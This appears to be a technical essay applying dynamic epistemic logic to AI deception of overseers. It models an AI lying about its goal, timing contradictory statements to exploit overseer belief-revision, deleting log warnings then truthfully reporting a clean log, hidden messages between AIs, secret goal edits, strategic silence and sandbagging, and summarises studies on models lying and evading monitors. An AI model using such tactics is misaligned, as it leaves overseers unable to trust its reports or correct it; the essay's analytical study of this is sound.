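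Conditional belief describes in advance how b would react to new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this *static* belief change, because the information concerns the situation before b receives it. For example, conditional on the Moore sentence "m, and b does not believe it", b can consistently believe that the sentence was true before anyone said it. But if someone tells b the sentence, b comes to believe m, which makes the sentence false. The encyclopedia calls this *dynamic* belief change, and it requires an operation on the model.

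### Three degrees of trust

Baltag and Smets describe three such operations and trace their use in this setting to Johan van Benthem. The operations differ in how much the agent trusts the source of a proposition P.

**Update** suits a source that cannot be wrong. As before, it deletes the worlds where the announcement is false and leaves the ranking of the remaining worlds unchanged, so it is unsuitable for modelling lies.

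**Radical upgrade** suits a source that the agent trusts strongly but not absolutely. Every world where P is true moves above every world where P is false, and the old order remains within each group. Formally, the new ordering ranks s at least as high as t if P holds at s but not at t, or if P has the same truth value at both and s ≤ t held before.

**Conservative upgrade** suits a rumour. It moves only the most plausible P-worlds to the top and leaves the order of the others unchanged.

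In their example, a pollster named Charles thinks it most plausible that Mary will vote Democrat, next that she will abstain, and least plausible that she will vote Republican, which is what she will in fact do. He then hears that she will not vote Democrat. All three operations lead him to believe that she will abstain. But suppose he later learns that she will vote after all. If he had made a radical upgrade, he concludes that she will vote Republican, because that upgrade ranked both non-Democrat worlds above the Democrat one. If he had made a conservative upgrade, he goes back to believing that she will vote Democrat, because the Democrat world had dropped only to second place.

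Charles would have held the same belief after one statement whichever operation he used. But his conditional beliefs depend on the operation, and they determine what he comes to believe after the next statement.

The operations can also be written as action models whose events are ranked by plausibility. In *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2016), Baltag and Smets combine such a model with a plausibility model using the Action-Priority update, which gives new information priority over prior beliefs. The update ranks pairs of worlds and events by the plausibility of the events, and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties.

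If b considers the event *truth* more plausible than the event *lie* when the AI says "not m", then the pair (not-m world, truth) is more plausible to b than (m-world, lie), so b believes ¬m. In agent announcement logic b had no arrow to the lie, but here b still considers the lie possible, though less plausible, and can come back to it.

### The AI and the inspector contradict each other

The revising overseer, b, starts with the two worlds equally plausible. When the AI says "not m", the ¬m-world becomes more plausible, and b believes ¬m. When the inspector then says "m", the m-world becomes more plausible, and b believes m. Radical and conservative upgrades give the same result here because there are only two worlds. If the inspector speaks before the AI, b ends up believing ¬m, even though b has already heard the truth from the inspector.

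The three listeners' final beliefs below follow from the definitions above. In each case m is true, the AI is lying and the inspector is honest.

| Overseer b | AI says "not m", then inspector says "m" | Inspector says "m", then AI says "not m" |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Everything, including m and ¬m | Everything, including m and ¬m |
| Skeptical | ¬m, and that the inspector lied | m, and that the AI lied |
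| Revising | m, and that the AI lied | ¬m, and that the inspector lied |

The skeptic keeps the first statement and the reviser keeps the last, so whether either is right depends only on the order of the statements. An AI that knew how b responds to contradictions could mislead b by speaking first if b is a skeptic and last if b is a reviser. It could also restore a reviser's false belief by repeating "not m" after the inspector's report.

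### Speakers who can be wrong

This pattern is less robust than the table suggests, because it relies on b's certainty that neither speaker can be mistaken about m. To drop that assumption, add two worlds to the model:

- In x, m is true but the AI believes ¬m, while the inspector believes m. (The previous section used this world to represent an AI that is unaware of its own goal.)
- In y, m is false but the inspector believes m, while the AI believes ¬m.

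The m-world is still actual, and the credulous overseer b initially considers all four worlds possible. After the AI says "not m", b keeps the arrows to the not-m world, x and y, since the AI believes ¬m in all three. After the inspector says "m", b keeps only the arrows to x and y. The overseer's beliefs are now consistent. In both remaining worlds, both speakers are sincere and one of them is wrong, but b cannot tell which. The order of the announcements makes no difference, since b ends up with the worlds where both speakers believe what they say.

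How b responds depends a good deal on whose mistakes b allows for. Suppose b considers y possible but not x, because b thinks that inspectors make mistakes but an AI surely knows its own goal. Then only y is compatible with both speakers being sincere, and m is false in y. So b believes the AI's lie in both orders and attributes the inspector's report to error, because of an assumption that seems modest about human judgement.

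The skeptic's rule also needs another look. In the four-world model b always has an arrow to some world where the speaker is sincere, so b never rejects anything and reasons exactly like the credulous overseer. To bring back a skeptic who sticks to the first statement, b has to take a believable statement as true as well as sincere. The following rule, built for this example, does that and gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt:

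1. If b considers it possible that φ is true and the speaker believes it, b keeps only the arrows to worlds where both hold.
2. If not, but b considers it possible that the speaker believes φ, b keeps only the arrows to worlds where the speaker does. In all of them φ is false, so b concludes that the speaker is mistaken.
3. If b is sure that the speaker does not believe φ, b's arrows stay as they are, and b concludes that the speaker is lying or bluffing.

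When the AI speaks first, this charitably skeptical overseer b keeps the not-m world and y. After the inspector says "m", only y remains, so the overseer believes not m and thinks the inspector is mistaken. When the inspector speaks first, the overseer keeps the m-world and x, and after the AI says "not m", only x remains. The overseer is then right about m but wrongly thinks the AI is sincerely confused. Because it is charitable, the overseer accuses neither the honest inspector nor the lying AI of lying.

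Suppose the reviser considers the original two worlds equally plausible, and x and y less plausible, since mistakes are rarer than accurate beliefs. When b upgrades with "the speaker believes φ", the two kinds of upgrade now give different results.

With radical upgrades, the AI's "not m" moves the not-m world, x and y above the m-world. The inspector's "m" then moves the m-world, x and y above the not-m world. Since x and y were already above the m-world, they end up at the top. The overseer is therefore unsure about m and believes that somebody made an honest mistake. Reversing the order of the statements leads to the same belief. With conservative upgrades, the AI's statement moves only the not-m world to the top, and the inspector's statement then moves only the m-world to the top. The overseer therefore believes m and, correctly, that the AI lied. If the AI speaks last, the overseer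 instead believes not m and that the inspector lied.

| Overseer b, if either speaker may be mistaken | AI first | Inspector first |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Unsure about m; one speaker is mistaken | Unsure about m; one speaker is mistaken |
| Skeptical, charitable | ¬m; the inspector is mistaken | m; the AI is mistaken |
| Revising, radical upgrades | Unsure about m; one speaker is mistaken | Unsure about m; one speaker is mistaken |
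| Revising, conservative upgrades | m; the AI lied | ¬m; the inspector lied |

The credulous overseer and the radical reviser reach the same beliefs, but the credulous overseer has no arrow left to the actual world and so can never again suspect that the AI lied. The reviser still ranks that world, though below x and y, and can return to it.

The upgrade could instead use φ itself, so that b trusts that the statement is true and not just that the speaker is sincere. In that case b believes the last speaker under radical upgrades too.

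### The listener who suspects a lie

So far b has suspected a lie only as a last resort, or not at all. Van Ditmarsch justifies this default with findings from psychology that people usually believe what they hear and that detecting lies takes effort. An AI's overseer may want to consider from the start that the AI could be lying.

Van Ditmarsch points to a logic by Liu and Wang that does this with *agent types*. Its formulas can refer explicitly to truthful, lying and bluffing speakers. The talk abstract *Reasoning about Agent Types* connects the approach to George Boolos's "Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever" and to Raymond Smullyan's puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Solving these puzzles largely means finding out each speaker's type.

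A possible world now specifies each speaker's type along with the facts. The type determines what a speaker can say. A truth-teller says φ only if she believes φ, and a liar says φ only if she believes ¬φ. When b hears a statement, b rules out the worlds where that speaker could not have made it.

In a small version for the running example, the AI and the inspector both know whether m is true, and each is either a truth-teller or a liar. That gives eight worlds: two possibilities for m, times two types for each speaker. The AI's "not m" leaves the four in which m is false and the AI is a truth-teller, or m is true and it is a liar. The inspector's "m" leaves two:

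- m is true, the AI is a liar and the inspector is a truth-teller.
- m is false, the AI is a truth-teller and the inspector is a liar.

So b learns from the contradiction that exactly one speaker is a liar, but learns nothing about m. The order of the statements again makes no difference. None of b's beliefs is false, because b rules out only worlds in which the conversation could not have happened, and it did happen in the actual world. Suspicion protects b from both deception and collapse, but b learns less from honest speakers.

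To decide between the two remaining worlds, b needs other information about the speakers. If b knows that the inspector is a truth-teller, b learns from the two statements that m is true and that the AI is a liar. If b only thinks a lying inspector is less plausible than a lying AI, b ranks the two worlds accordingly and believes the same things. Neither result depends on the order of the statements, which seems a worse basis for settling a disagreement than information about the speakers.

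In the puzzles, b could also find out the speaker's type by asking a question b already knows the answer to. Even without knowing the type, b could learn from a single speaker whether m is true by asking "If I asked you whether m is true, would you say yes?" If m is true, a truth-teller would say yes to the inner question and reports this correctly. A liar would say no to the inner question, but lies about this and so also answers yes. If m is false, both answer no.

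These methods depend on liars lying about everything. An AI that misleads its overseers would more plausibly answer test questions correctly and lie only about its goal, which makes it closer to the type of speaker who may say anything. If b allows that either speaker could also be of this type, the two conflicting statements rule out only that both are truth-tellers or that both are liars.

### Beliefs that withstand the truth

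A revising overseer can lose any belief it does not also know to be true. *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* has an operator □ for a more secure kind of belief, *safe belief*, which is a version of the philosopher Keith Lehrer's "indefeasible knowledge". At a world s, b safely believes φ if φ is true at s and at every other world that b considers at least as plausible as s.

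A safe belief survives any true information about the facts. Suppose b learns ψ, which is true at the actual world s. The most plausible ψ-worlds are then at least as plausible as s, so φ is true in all of them and b still believes φ. Conversely, if φ is false at some world t that is at least as plausible as s, b would stop believing φ after learning the true information that the actual world is s or t.

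A true belief is unsafe if learning something true can overturn it. Suppose m is false in the actual world, y, but the inspector believes m. The overseer, b, ranks three worlds by plausibility. In the first, m is false and the inspector does not believe m. In the second, m is true and the inspector believes it. The third is y. Because b considers the first world most plausible, it correctly believes ¬m. Then b learns, truly, that the inspector believes m. This holds only in the second world and y, and b considers the second more plausible, so it now falsely believes m.

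Agent b cannot tell which of its beliefs are safe, because it believes that all of them are, including the false ones. If b believes φ, then φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. The worlds at least as plausible as any one of these are the most plausible worlds themselves, so φ is safely believed at each of them. So b believes that its belief in φ is safe. An overseer who has accepted the AI's lie likewise believes that their belief in the lie is safe.

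If all further statements are true and informative enough, and b trusts them strongly, b eventually recovers. Baltag and Smets prove that any infinite series of true radical upgrades on a finite model eventually stops changing the agent's beliefs. If the series also contains enough information to single out the actual world, as far as the language can describe it, the agent ends up believing all and only the truths of that language, though she may never know that her beliefs have reached this point. The theorem applies to any initial ranking, including one distorted by an earlier lie.

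Even this guarantee fails with conservative upgrades, because a listener who hears only true information can alternate forever between two false beliefs. Suppose Charles repeatedly hears the rumour "Either Mary will vote Republican, or your beliefs about whether she votes Democrat are wrong." The rumour is true every time, because Mary will vote Republican. If Charles believes that she will vote Democrat, hearing it makes him believe that she will abstain. Hearing it again makes him return to believing that she will vote Democrat, and the cycle repeats.

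All of these guarantees fail as soon as one speaker lies. Suppose the inspector has convinced b of m. The m-world is the actual world and b ranks it as most plausible, so b believes m safely, and no true statement about the facts could change that. If the AI then falsely says "not m", the not-m world moves to the top and b loses a true, safe belief, because safety protects a belief only against true information. Anything b knows survives the lie, since radical and conservative upgrades reorder the worlds without adding or removing any. But to know m, b would need evidence stronger than anyone's word, enough to rule out the not-m world altogether.

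## Deception without a false statement

Every deception so far has involved a statement that the speaker did not believe. An overseer who could compare each statement with what the AI believed at the time would catch every such deception. But b can also form false beliefs when everyone speaks sincerely, because of a message b never sees, a change b does not notice, a true remark or a silence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists omission and technically true but misleading statements alongside fabrication. Action models can represent these cases too, because what b comes to believe depends on b's arrows between events, whether or not anyone says anything false.

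### A message the overseer does not notice

Add a second AI, d, to the two-world model. Like b, d does not know whether m is true. The m-world is actual, and a truthfully tells d that m over a channel b does not watch. The action model has two events:

- *tell*, with precondition B_a m. The agents a and d each have a loop here, and b's only arrow leads to *skip*.
- *skip*, which can happen in any world and changes nothing. Every agent has a loop here.

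The event *tell* can happen only in the m-world, and *skip* can happen in both, so product update gives three worlds. The actual one is (m-world, tell). The arrows are:

- a: a loop at each world.
- d: a loop at (m-world, tell), and arrows in all directions between the two *skip* worlds.
- b: from each of the three worlds to both *skip* worlds.

So d now believes m, while b is still unsure about m and believes that d is unsure too. That belief about d was true before the message and is now false. The two *skip* worlds are an exact copy of the original model, so none of b's beliefs has changed. Both a and d know that b is mistaken about d.

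The message alone does not stop a cautious overseer b from pressing the switch, because b still considers m possible. The message does harm if b relies on d's ignorance, for instance by having d review a's work on the assumption that a and d have not communicated.

*Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2008) contrasts two ways of looking at a coin under a cup. If Anne looks without Bill noticing, he wrongly believes that she still doesn't know how it landed. If he watches her look but can't see the coin himself, he learns that she knows how it landed, but not which side is up. Logicians often call the second kind of event semi-private.

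In the running example, b might see an encrypted message pass from a to d. The possible events are "a tells d that m" and "a tells d that not m", and b has arrows between them in all directions. Afterwards b is still unsure about m but correctly believes that d knows whether m. Seeing the message pass prevents the false belief even if b cannot read it, provided b is right that the message is sincere and about m.

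### Changing the facts in secret

To model tampering, an event also needs *postconditions*, which specify the facts after it. For each basic fact p, the event e has a formula post(e)(p), and p is true at the new world (s, e) exactly when post(e)(p) was true at s. This replaces the step of product update that copies the old facts. The rule for computing facts changes accordingly:

[e]p ↔ (pre(e) → post(e)(p)).

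If an event e does not change a fact p, post(e)(p) is p. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that postconditions that only set facts to true or false can reproduce the effect of any others.

Suppose a logging system records a warning when the AI's actions do not fit its assigned goal. Let *clean* mean that the log contains no warning, and let *altered* mean that somebody has tampered with it. At first the log contains a warning in the m-world and is clean in the not-m world, and nobody has altered it in either. The overseer has not read the log yet.

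The AI now deletes the warning. The event *wipe* requires that the log is not clean, and it makes both *clean* and *altered* true. From *wipe*, b's only arrow leads to *skip*. The product has these worlds:

| World | m | clean | altered | Does b consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (m-world, wipe), actual | True | True | True | No |
| (m-world, skip) | True | False | False | Yes |
| (not-m world, skip) | False | True | False | Yes |

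Agent b still believes that nobody has altered the log and that the log is clean exactly when the AI pursues its assigned goal, but both beliefs are now false.

The AI could also change its own goal. Suppose an inspection has established beyond doubt that m is false, so the model contains only the ¬m world, with a loop for every agent. The AI then makes m true by editing the file that specifies its goal. Because b again believes that nothing happened, b still believes ¬m. No lie could have overturned what b knew before the edit, but a change in the facts can make that knowledge out of date. An inspection supports conclusions about the present only if b can also rule out unnoticed changes since then.

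Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) give a similar example, in which agent a learns that p was true and has just become false, while agent b notices nothing. Their models represent knowledge, so b ends up not knowing whether p is true or whether a knows it. For b to be mistaken rather than uncertain, b's arrow from the secret event must lead only to *skip*.

An overseer who suspects tampering is also uncertain rather than mistaken. In another of van Ditmarsch and Kooi's coin examples, Anne looks at the coin and turns it to tails by sleight of hand, and Bill considers it possible that she has done this. He cannot tell which side is up, but he has no false belief about the coin.

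Van Ditmarsch and Kooi also prove that, for any finite model and any consistent formula, some event makes the formula true. So any consistent combination of facts and false beliefs can result from some event. The theorem does not address whether the AI can bring that event about.

### A true statement that misleads

After deleting the warning, the AI tells b, "The log is clean." This is true, and the AI believes it. If b is credulous, it keeps only the arrows to worlds where the AI believes that the log is clean, which leaves only those to (not-m world, skip). Now b correctly believes that the log is clean and falsely believes ¬m. Under the cautious rule, b leaves the switch alone.

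The plain lie "not m" had the same effect on the switch. But here an auditor who compared the AI's words with the facts or with the AI's beliefs would find no discrepancy before or after the statement.

The listener's rule for truthful statements gives the exact condition for this. For any χ without belief operators,

[!_a clean]B_b χ ↔ (B_a clean → B_b(B_a clean → χ)).

So the AI's true statement makes b believe χ exactly when b already believed that χ holds if the AI believes the log is clean. When χ is ¬m, that earlier belief was true until the AI deleted the warning.

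In this model b already believed that nobody had altered the log. A more careful overseer might allow for tampering but trust the logging software to flag it. We can represent this with an event *flagged*, which makes *altered* true and leaves a warning in the log. From *wipe*, b now has arrows to *skip* and *flagged*, so b is unsure whether anyone has altered the log. When the AI says that the log is clean, b rules out the world with the flagged alteration and concludes that nobody tampered with the log. The true statement now produces the false belief, because b wrongly thought that a clean log meant no tampering.

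If b instead considers *wipe* possible from the start, the statement is compatible with both an aligned AI with an untouched log and a misaligned AI that has deleted the warning. The cautious overseer therefore presses the switch. But a clean log then cannot reassure this overseer even when the AI is aligned.

*The Construction of Impossibility* (Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg, 2016) draws on stage magicians' manuals to explain how one false object or action can make genuine ones deceptive. Once the audience has a wrong picture of the situation, it also draws wrong conclusions from genuine objects and actions. The manuals advise performers to let spectators infer that a prop is normal, because saying so arouses suspicion.

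Other misleading truths depend on what the listener expects a helpful speaker to mention. In an example from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. She also saw him leave, but expects Bob to infer that he may still be there. One way to model this is to give Alice's answer the precondition that she believes she saw Jim in the cafeteria. Bob's arrow then leads to an event with the further precondition that she has no later news of Jim, so Bob understands what she said but draws a false conclusion from what she left out.

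### Silence that counts as a report

Van Ditmarsch holds that a person can lie by failing to act when everyone knows the protocol, although philosophers who write about lying often hold that an omission is not a lie. His example is the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks those who know that they are muddy to step forward.

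Suppose there are two children and only the first is muddy. She sees that the second is clean, so she knows the mud is on her own forehead. If she stays where she is, the second child reasons that she must see a muddy face, and falsely concludes that he is muddy.

For the running example, suppose a protocol requires the AI to report by noon if it believes m. When noon passes without a report, one of two events has happened:

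- *nothing to report*, with precondition ¬B_a m.
- *withheld*, with precondition B_a m.

The AI has a loop at each event, and the overseer b has an arrow from each event to *nothing to report*. In the two-world model, the product is the same as after the lie "not m", except for the names of the events. The overseer believes ¬m and leaves the switch alone.

Without the protocol, the AI could stay silent whatever it believed. Its silence would then be a *skip*, b would remain unsure about m, and a cautious b would press. The silence deceives b only because b trusts the AI to follow the protocol. A deadline is also necessary, because without one b could not tell a missing report from a late one.

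Silence under this protocol conveys slightly less than the statement "not m". An AI that is unsure about its goal also has nothing to report, so if b thinks the AI might be unsure, b may still consider m possible after the silence. If the AI were required to state "not m" each day, b could use the statement to rule out an honest AI that is unsure about its goal, but not an honest AI that is mistaken about it.

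*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a broader definition of withholding information, from Chiaki Sakama and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent withholds information if she believes that p is false, does not tell the listener so, and intends the listener to believe p. The definition requires no protocol, so it also covers an AI that deliberately lets the listener keep an old false belief. But it needs an operator for intention, which action models lack, and it applies even if the listener never comes to believe p.

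### A logic of misdirection

In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari use dynamic epistemic logic to analyse a conjuring trick called the French Drop. The magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right while hiding it in her left. They want to represent what the audience sees separately from what it believes.

To model deception without a false statement, Icard and Fervari add *observation atoms* to belief operators and action models with postconditions. The atom o_b p means that b observes that p, and o_b ¬p means that b observes that p is false. The two atoms can both be false but cannot both be true. In an illusion, o_b p is true although p is false. Observing something also does not imply believing it, since a person can see a shape in the water without taking it for a fish. Icard and Fervari use the term *epistemic observation* for cases where b observes p and believes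 that b observes p.

They use four types of action: telling and showing, each either truthful or deceptive. Telling changes beliefs by restricting the listener's arrows. Showing also uses postconditions to change what the audience observes. Their model of the trick has three stages:

1. The coin is in the magician's left hand. The audience considers it possible that the coin is in her left hand, her right hand or neither.
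2. The magician makes the fake pass. The coin stays where it is, but the audience now observes it in her right hand. The audience's only arrow leads to an event that really moves the coin, so it believes that the coin has moved.
3. The magician shows the coin in her left hand, and the audience's observations become correct.

In the fake pass, the facts stay the same while the audience believes they have changed, whereas deleting the warning changes the facts while b believes they have stayed the same. Icard and Fervari treat hiding the coin as a consequence of simulating the pass, so they do not model it as a separate event.

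In the third stage, the reveal, the audience's beliefs become inconsistent. Under Icard and Fervari's definitions, the audience can interpret the reveal only as an event in which the magician does not see the coin in her right hand. After the fake pass, however, she does see it there in every world the audience considers possible. The audience therefore loses all its arrows and believes everything, including the truth about the coin. Icard and Fervari describe its final beliefs as correct, though they acknowledge that updates in their logic can make beliefs inconsistent and accept this as a standard limitation.

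Their definition of verbal omission has a related problem. It requires that a believes p, that b believes ¬p, and that b would no longer believe ¬p if a truthfully said p. But when a credulous b who believes ¬p hears p, b loses every arrow and so believes everything, including ¬p, which means that no case can satisfy the definition. Requiring b's beliefs to stay consistent, as Icard and Fervari do in a related theorem, removes the contradiction. But for a basic fact p, the third condition then always holds, so the definition covers every case in which a believes p and b believes ¬p. The protocol model is more specific because it represents the report that the AI should have made.

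As Icard and Fervari stress, the observation atoms do not represent attention. They can describe an overseer b who sees a warning on screen without taking it in, but explaining why b missed it requires an addition to the model. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) specifies which facts each agent attends to and derives the arrows between events from this. Inattentive agents believe that nothing happened or, in an extended version, assume a default truth value for whatever they missed. The examples above stipulated b's arrow to *skip*, but here it follows from what b attends to. These event models grow exponentially with the number of agents and facts, although Belardinelli and Bolander give a language that describes them compactly.

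Icard and Fervari also define surprise. When p turns out to be true, b is mildly surprised if b did not believe p, and more strongly surprised if b believed ¬p. They call this mismatch-based surprise, and the French Drop produces the stronger form. The formula for the stronger form, p ∧ B_b ¬p, also describes exactly when a true announcement of p makes a credulous listener's beliefs inconsistent. So the logic identifies when b should revise its beliefs, but has no operation for revising them.

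They use *astonishment* for the discovery of something that b had never considered, such as a banknote appearing in place of the coin. Their formula is p ∧ ¬B_b p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p. But the overseer in the original two-world example satisfies this formula for m, even though the overseer is wondering whether m is true. The formula does not distinguish an open question from a possibility that never occurred to b. Worlds and arrows alone cannot make this distinction, because every world makes each fact either true or false.

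### What a later observation can reveal

With plain action models, a later true observation never corrects b's false belief about an unchanging fact, because it can only remove arrows.

An overseer who revises beliefs can do better. The results below use Baltag and Smets's Action-Priority update and assume that b ranks the innocent event above the secret one in each case: *skip* above *tell*, *wipe* or the change of goal, and *nothing to report* above *withheld*. The actual world then stays in the model, though b considers it less plausible. The results also assume that later observations are infallible, so b can delete the worlds they contradict.

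| Case | What b falsely believes | True observation that leaves b deceived | True observation that exposes the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private message | d is unsure about m | m | d believes m |
| Deleted warning | Nobody altered the log | The log is clean | Somebody altered the log |
| Secret change of goal | ¬m | m was false at the inspection | m |
| "The log is clean" | ¬m, and nobody altered the log | The log is clean | m, or somebody altered the log |
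| Silence under a protocol | ¬m, and the AI had nothing to report | No report arrived | m |

Neither learning m nor finding no warning in the log is enough on its own to show the overseer, b, that a warning was deleted. On learning m, b would conclude that the AI pursues the wrong goal and that the log must contain a warning. The overseer would realise that somebody had deleted the warning only after also reading the log and finding no warning there.

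If the AI has already said that the log is clean, and b considers truthful statements more plausible than lies, b only needs to learn m. The most plausible explanation is then that the AI deleted the warning before truthfully reporting a clean log. Checking the statement would not have exposed the deception, because the statement was true.

Smith and colleagues classify deceptions by the kind of check that would reveal them. Sometimes the audience only has to look more closely, as when a fake ten of diamonds has nine pips. Sometimes it has to intervene, for example by turning over a card. In other cases the present situation alone doesn't reveal the deception, and the audience has to compare that situation with what it remembers. If the audience's beliefs are consistent with the facts, as with b's belief that the log is clean, no check can reveal a discrepancy.

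To discover the private message, b would have to intervene, for instance by examining what d knows. To discover the deleted warning, if the AI left no other trace, b would have to compare the log with its past state. Martin Gardner's trick *Turnabout*, which Smith and colleagues analyse, is similar. The magician covers a triangle of ten coins with a sheet of paper and secretly moves three of them while handling the paper. When she removes the paper, the triangle points the other way. The audience can examine the coins and paper without finding anything wrong, because the only discrepancy is with where the coins were before. To detect the deletion, b would need a copy of the log made before the AI deleted the warning and kept where the AI could not alter it.

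## Representing an AI that misleads its overseers about its goals or state

In the running example, one fact, m, stands for the AI's goal, and two others, *clean* and *altered*, describe the log. These are enough to show how a lie or a deleted warning changes what the overseer b believes. To model a real system, one has to decide which other facts a possible world specifies, because b can only be right or wrong about facts that the worlds specify.

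### What the worlds specify

If a plain fact m represents the AI having the wrong goal, the overseer b can have beliefs about the AI's goal. If there are several candidate goals, the modeller adds one fact for each and makes exactly one of them true in each world. The overseer can then be right that the AI has a wrong goal but mistaken about which one. However, m does not specify what an AI with the wrong goal would do. In agent announcement logic, whether the AI can lie depends only on what it believes, so b cannot infer from m that the AI has a reason to hide m.

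A preference order, which ranks outcomes for the AI in each world, gives b a reason to doubt what the AI says. Suppose that in both worlds the AI prefers to keep running, and that b switches it off on hearing "m" but not on hearing "not m". The AI then does best by saying "not m" in both worlds. If b knows the AI's preferences and assumes that it acts on them, b learns nothing from the statement. To use preferences this way, the modeller also needs a theory of how the AI chooses, given its preferences and its expectations about b.

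An agent type instead specifies directly what the AI would say or do in each situation. The truth-tellers and liars of logic puzzles are simple types, but a type can also be "truthful except about its goal" or "follows instructions only under test". This lets b have beliefs about the AI's behaviour in situations that have not yet arisen. A type can also describe a system's behaviour without assuming that the behaviour has a purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a language model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. They think the model is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

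A world can specify both a goal and a type, and b can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, b might suspect that the AI has the wrong goal but be sure that it would admit this if asked.

Who knows a fact about the AI's state varies from fact to fact. When the AI has altered the log, it knows this and b does not. When a task is not done, b does not know this, and the AI may not either, because it may never have checked. b knows whether the AI is under test, but the AI may not. If the AI cannot tell a test from deployment, its arrows connect worlds that differ only in whether it is under test, so it has to behave the same way in both. b can therefore draw conclusions about deployment from a test.

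The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment. An AI that can do this no longer has arrows between test worlds and deployment worlds. If the overseer b believes that it still has them, b has a false belief about what the AI knows and may read too much into its test results.

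### From kinds of deception to kinds of event

*From Hallucination to Scheming* classifies deceptive outputs by their object (what they misrepresent), their mechanism (fabrication, omission or misleading truth) and their degree of goal-directedness. It also distinguishes three audiences: developers, evaluators and users. Action models have counterparts for all of these except goal-directedness. The object is the formula φ, the mechanism determines the kind of event, and the audience determines which agents have which arrows.

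The following mapping is new, but the events in it come from the logics already described.

| What the AI does | Event | What has to be true | What b takes it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reports that a task is done | Lie | The AI believes the task is not done | A truthful report |
| Claims success without having checked | Bluff | The AI has no belief either way | A truthful report |
| Makes a confident error | Mistake | The AI believes the task is done, but it is not | A truthful report |
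| Sends another AI a hidden message | Private event | The sender believes the message | Nothing |
| Underperforms deliberately in a test | Action read as a statement | The AI could have passed | An honest failure |

In the first three rows b ends up with the same arrows, because only the precondition differs.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses the word "bluff" when an AI exaggerates its abilities. In the logic, however, that is a lie if the AI believes it lacks the ability, and a bluff only if it has no opinion either way.

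Invented citations are also hard to classify. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 with fabrication rates between 6% and over 90%. In the logic, an invented citation is a mistake only if the AI believes the reference exists. If the AI has no information about whether the reference exists, it is bluffing, though people would ordinarily call this a confident error.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Let k mean that the AI can do some dangerous task, and suppose that b tests for this and the AI fails. The failure is either the event *cannot*, with precondition ¬k, or the event *holds back*, with precondition k. If b assumes that the AI always tries its best, b's only arrow from either event leads to *cannot*. When the AI holds back, b therefore comes to believe ¬k, just as b came to believe ¬m after the lie.

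After the lie, an overseer who doubts that the AI knows its own goal may remain unsure about m. Doubting the AI's self-knowledge doesn't help b after a failed test, because the failure removes b's arrows to every world where k is true, whatever the AI believes about its abilities. If b doubts the AI's effort, however, b also has an arrow to *holds back* and remains unsure about k.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, fits less well. Suppose b already falsely believes φ, and the AI says φ while believing ¬φ. This is a lie, but it leaves b's belief about φ unchanged and at most convinces b that the AI agrees. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* points out that philosophers also count keeping someone in a false belief as deception. To find such cases, one has to compare b's beliefs after the lie with what b would have believed after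 an honest answer, not with what b believed before.

### Three documented cases

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 38 language models would lie in a text version of a party game with hidden roles. Each model was secretly the leader of one side and received an invented record of the game up to the sixth round. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and admitting its role would probably lose it the game. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

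All 38 models lied about their role at least once. So did all six models that played a version with snails and slugs in place of political parties. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the result is weak evidence of how often any one model lies.

This case fits the precondition of a lie unusually well, because the prompt told the model its role, so ignorance cannot explain the false answer. It provides no evidence about how a lie changes the listener's beliefs, since the other players existed only as text in the prompt. The models were also playing a game in which lying is a normal move, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character amounts to strategic deception.

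In a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also discuss, one instance of a model summarised loan applications and a second instance used the summaries to decide on the loans. The researchers had deliberately biased the data so that training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality explicitly. The trained model still achieved high accuracy because its summaries conveyed nationality indirectly, which resembled sending a hidden message.

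If we represent the monitor as an agent, it has the same kind of false belief as b had after one AI secretly told another that m. The monitor believes that the second instance has not learned something that it has learned. But b never saw the message, whereas the monitor read every summary. An event can therefore be private in the logical sense even if the overseer sees all of it, as long as the overseer mistakes it for a different event.

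Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that the model planned this. Because the task was so narrow, they expect that the model had instead learned a habit of describing some applicants more critically. The monitor has the same false belief whether the model planned its behavior or acted out of habit.

The third case concerns behaviour in tests. *From Hallucination to Scheming* reports work by Fan and colleagues (2025), who found that frontier models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. Reasoning models recognised evaluations 16% more often. This is evidence that models can know they are under test and act on it, which deliberate underperformance requires, but not that they hide abilities. However, an overseer also reads good behaviour in a test as a statement that the AI behaves this way in general.

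### Intention

*The formal-logical characterisation* lists five conditions that philosophers commonly place on a definition of lying. The speaker must make a statement, address it to someone, believe it is false, and intend to deceive. The fifth condition is that the definition must not require the deception to succeed. Agent announcement logic leaves out the intention to deceive.

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, include it. Besides belief, their logic has an operator I_a φ for "a intends φ" and an operator C_ab φ for "a communicates φ to b", each with its own arrows between worlds. They define a lie as

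LIE_ab(φ) = C_ab φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ I_a B_b φ.

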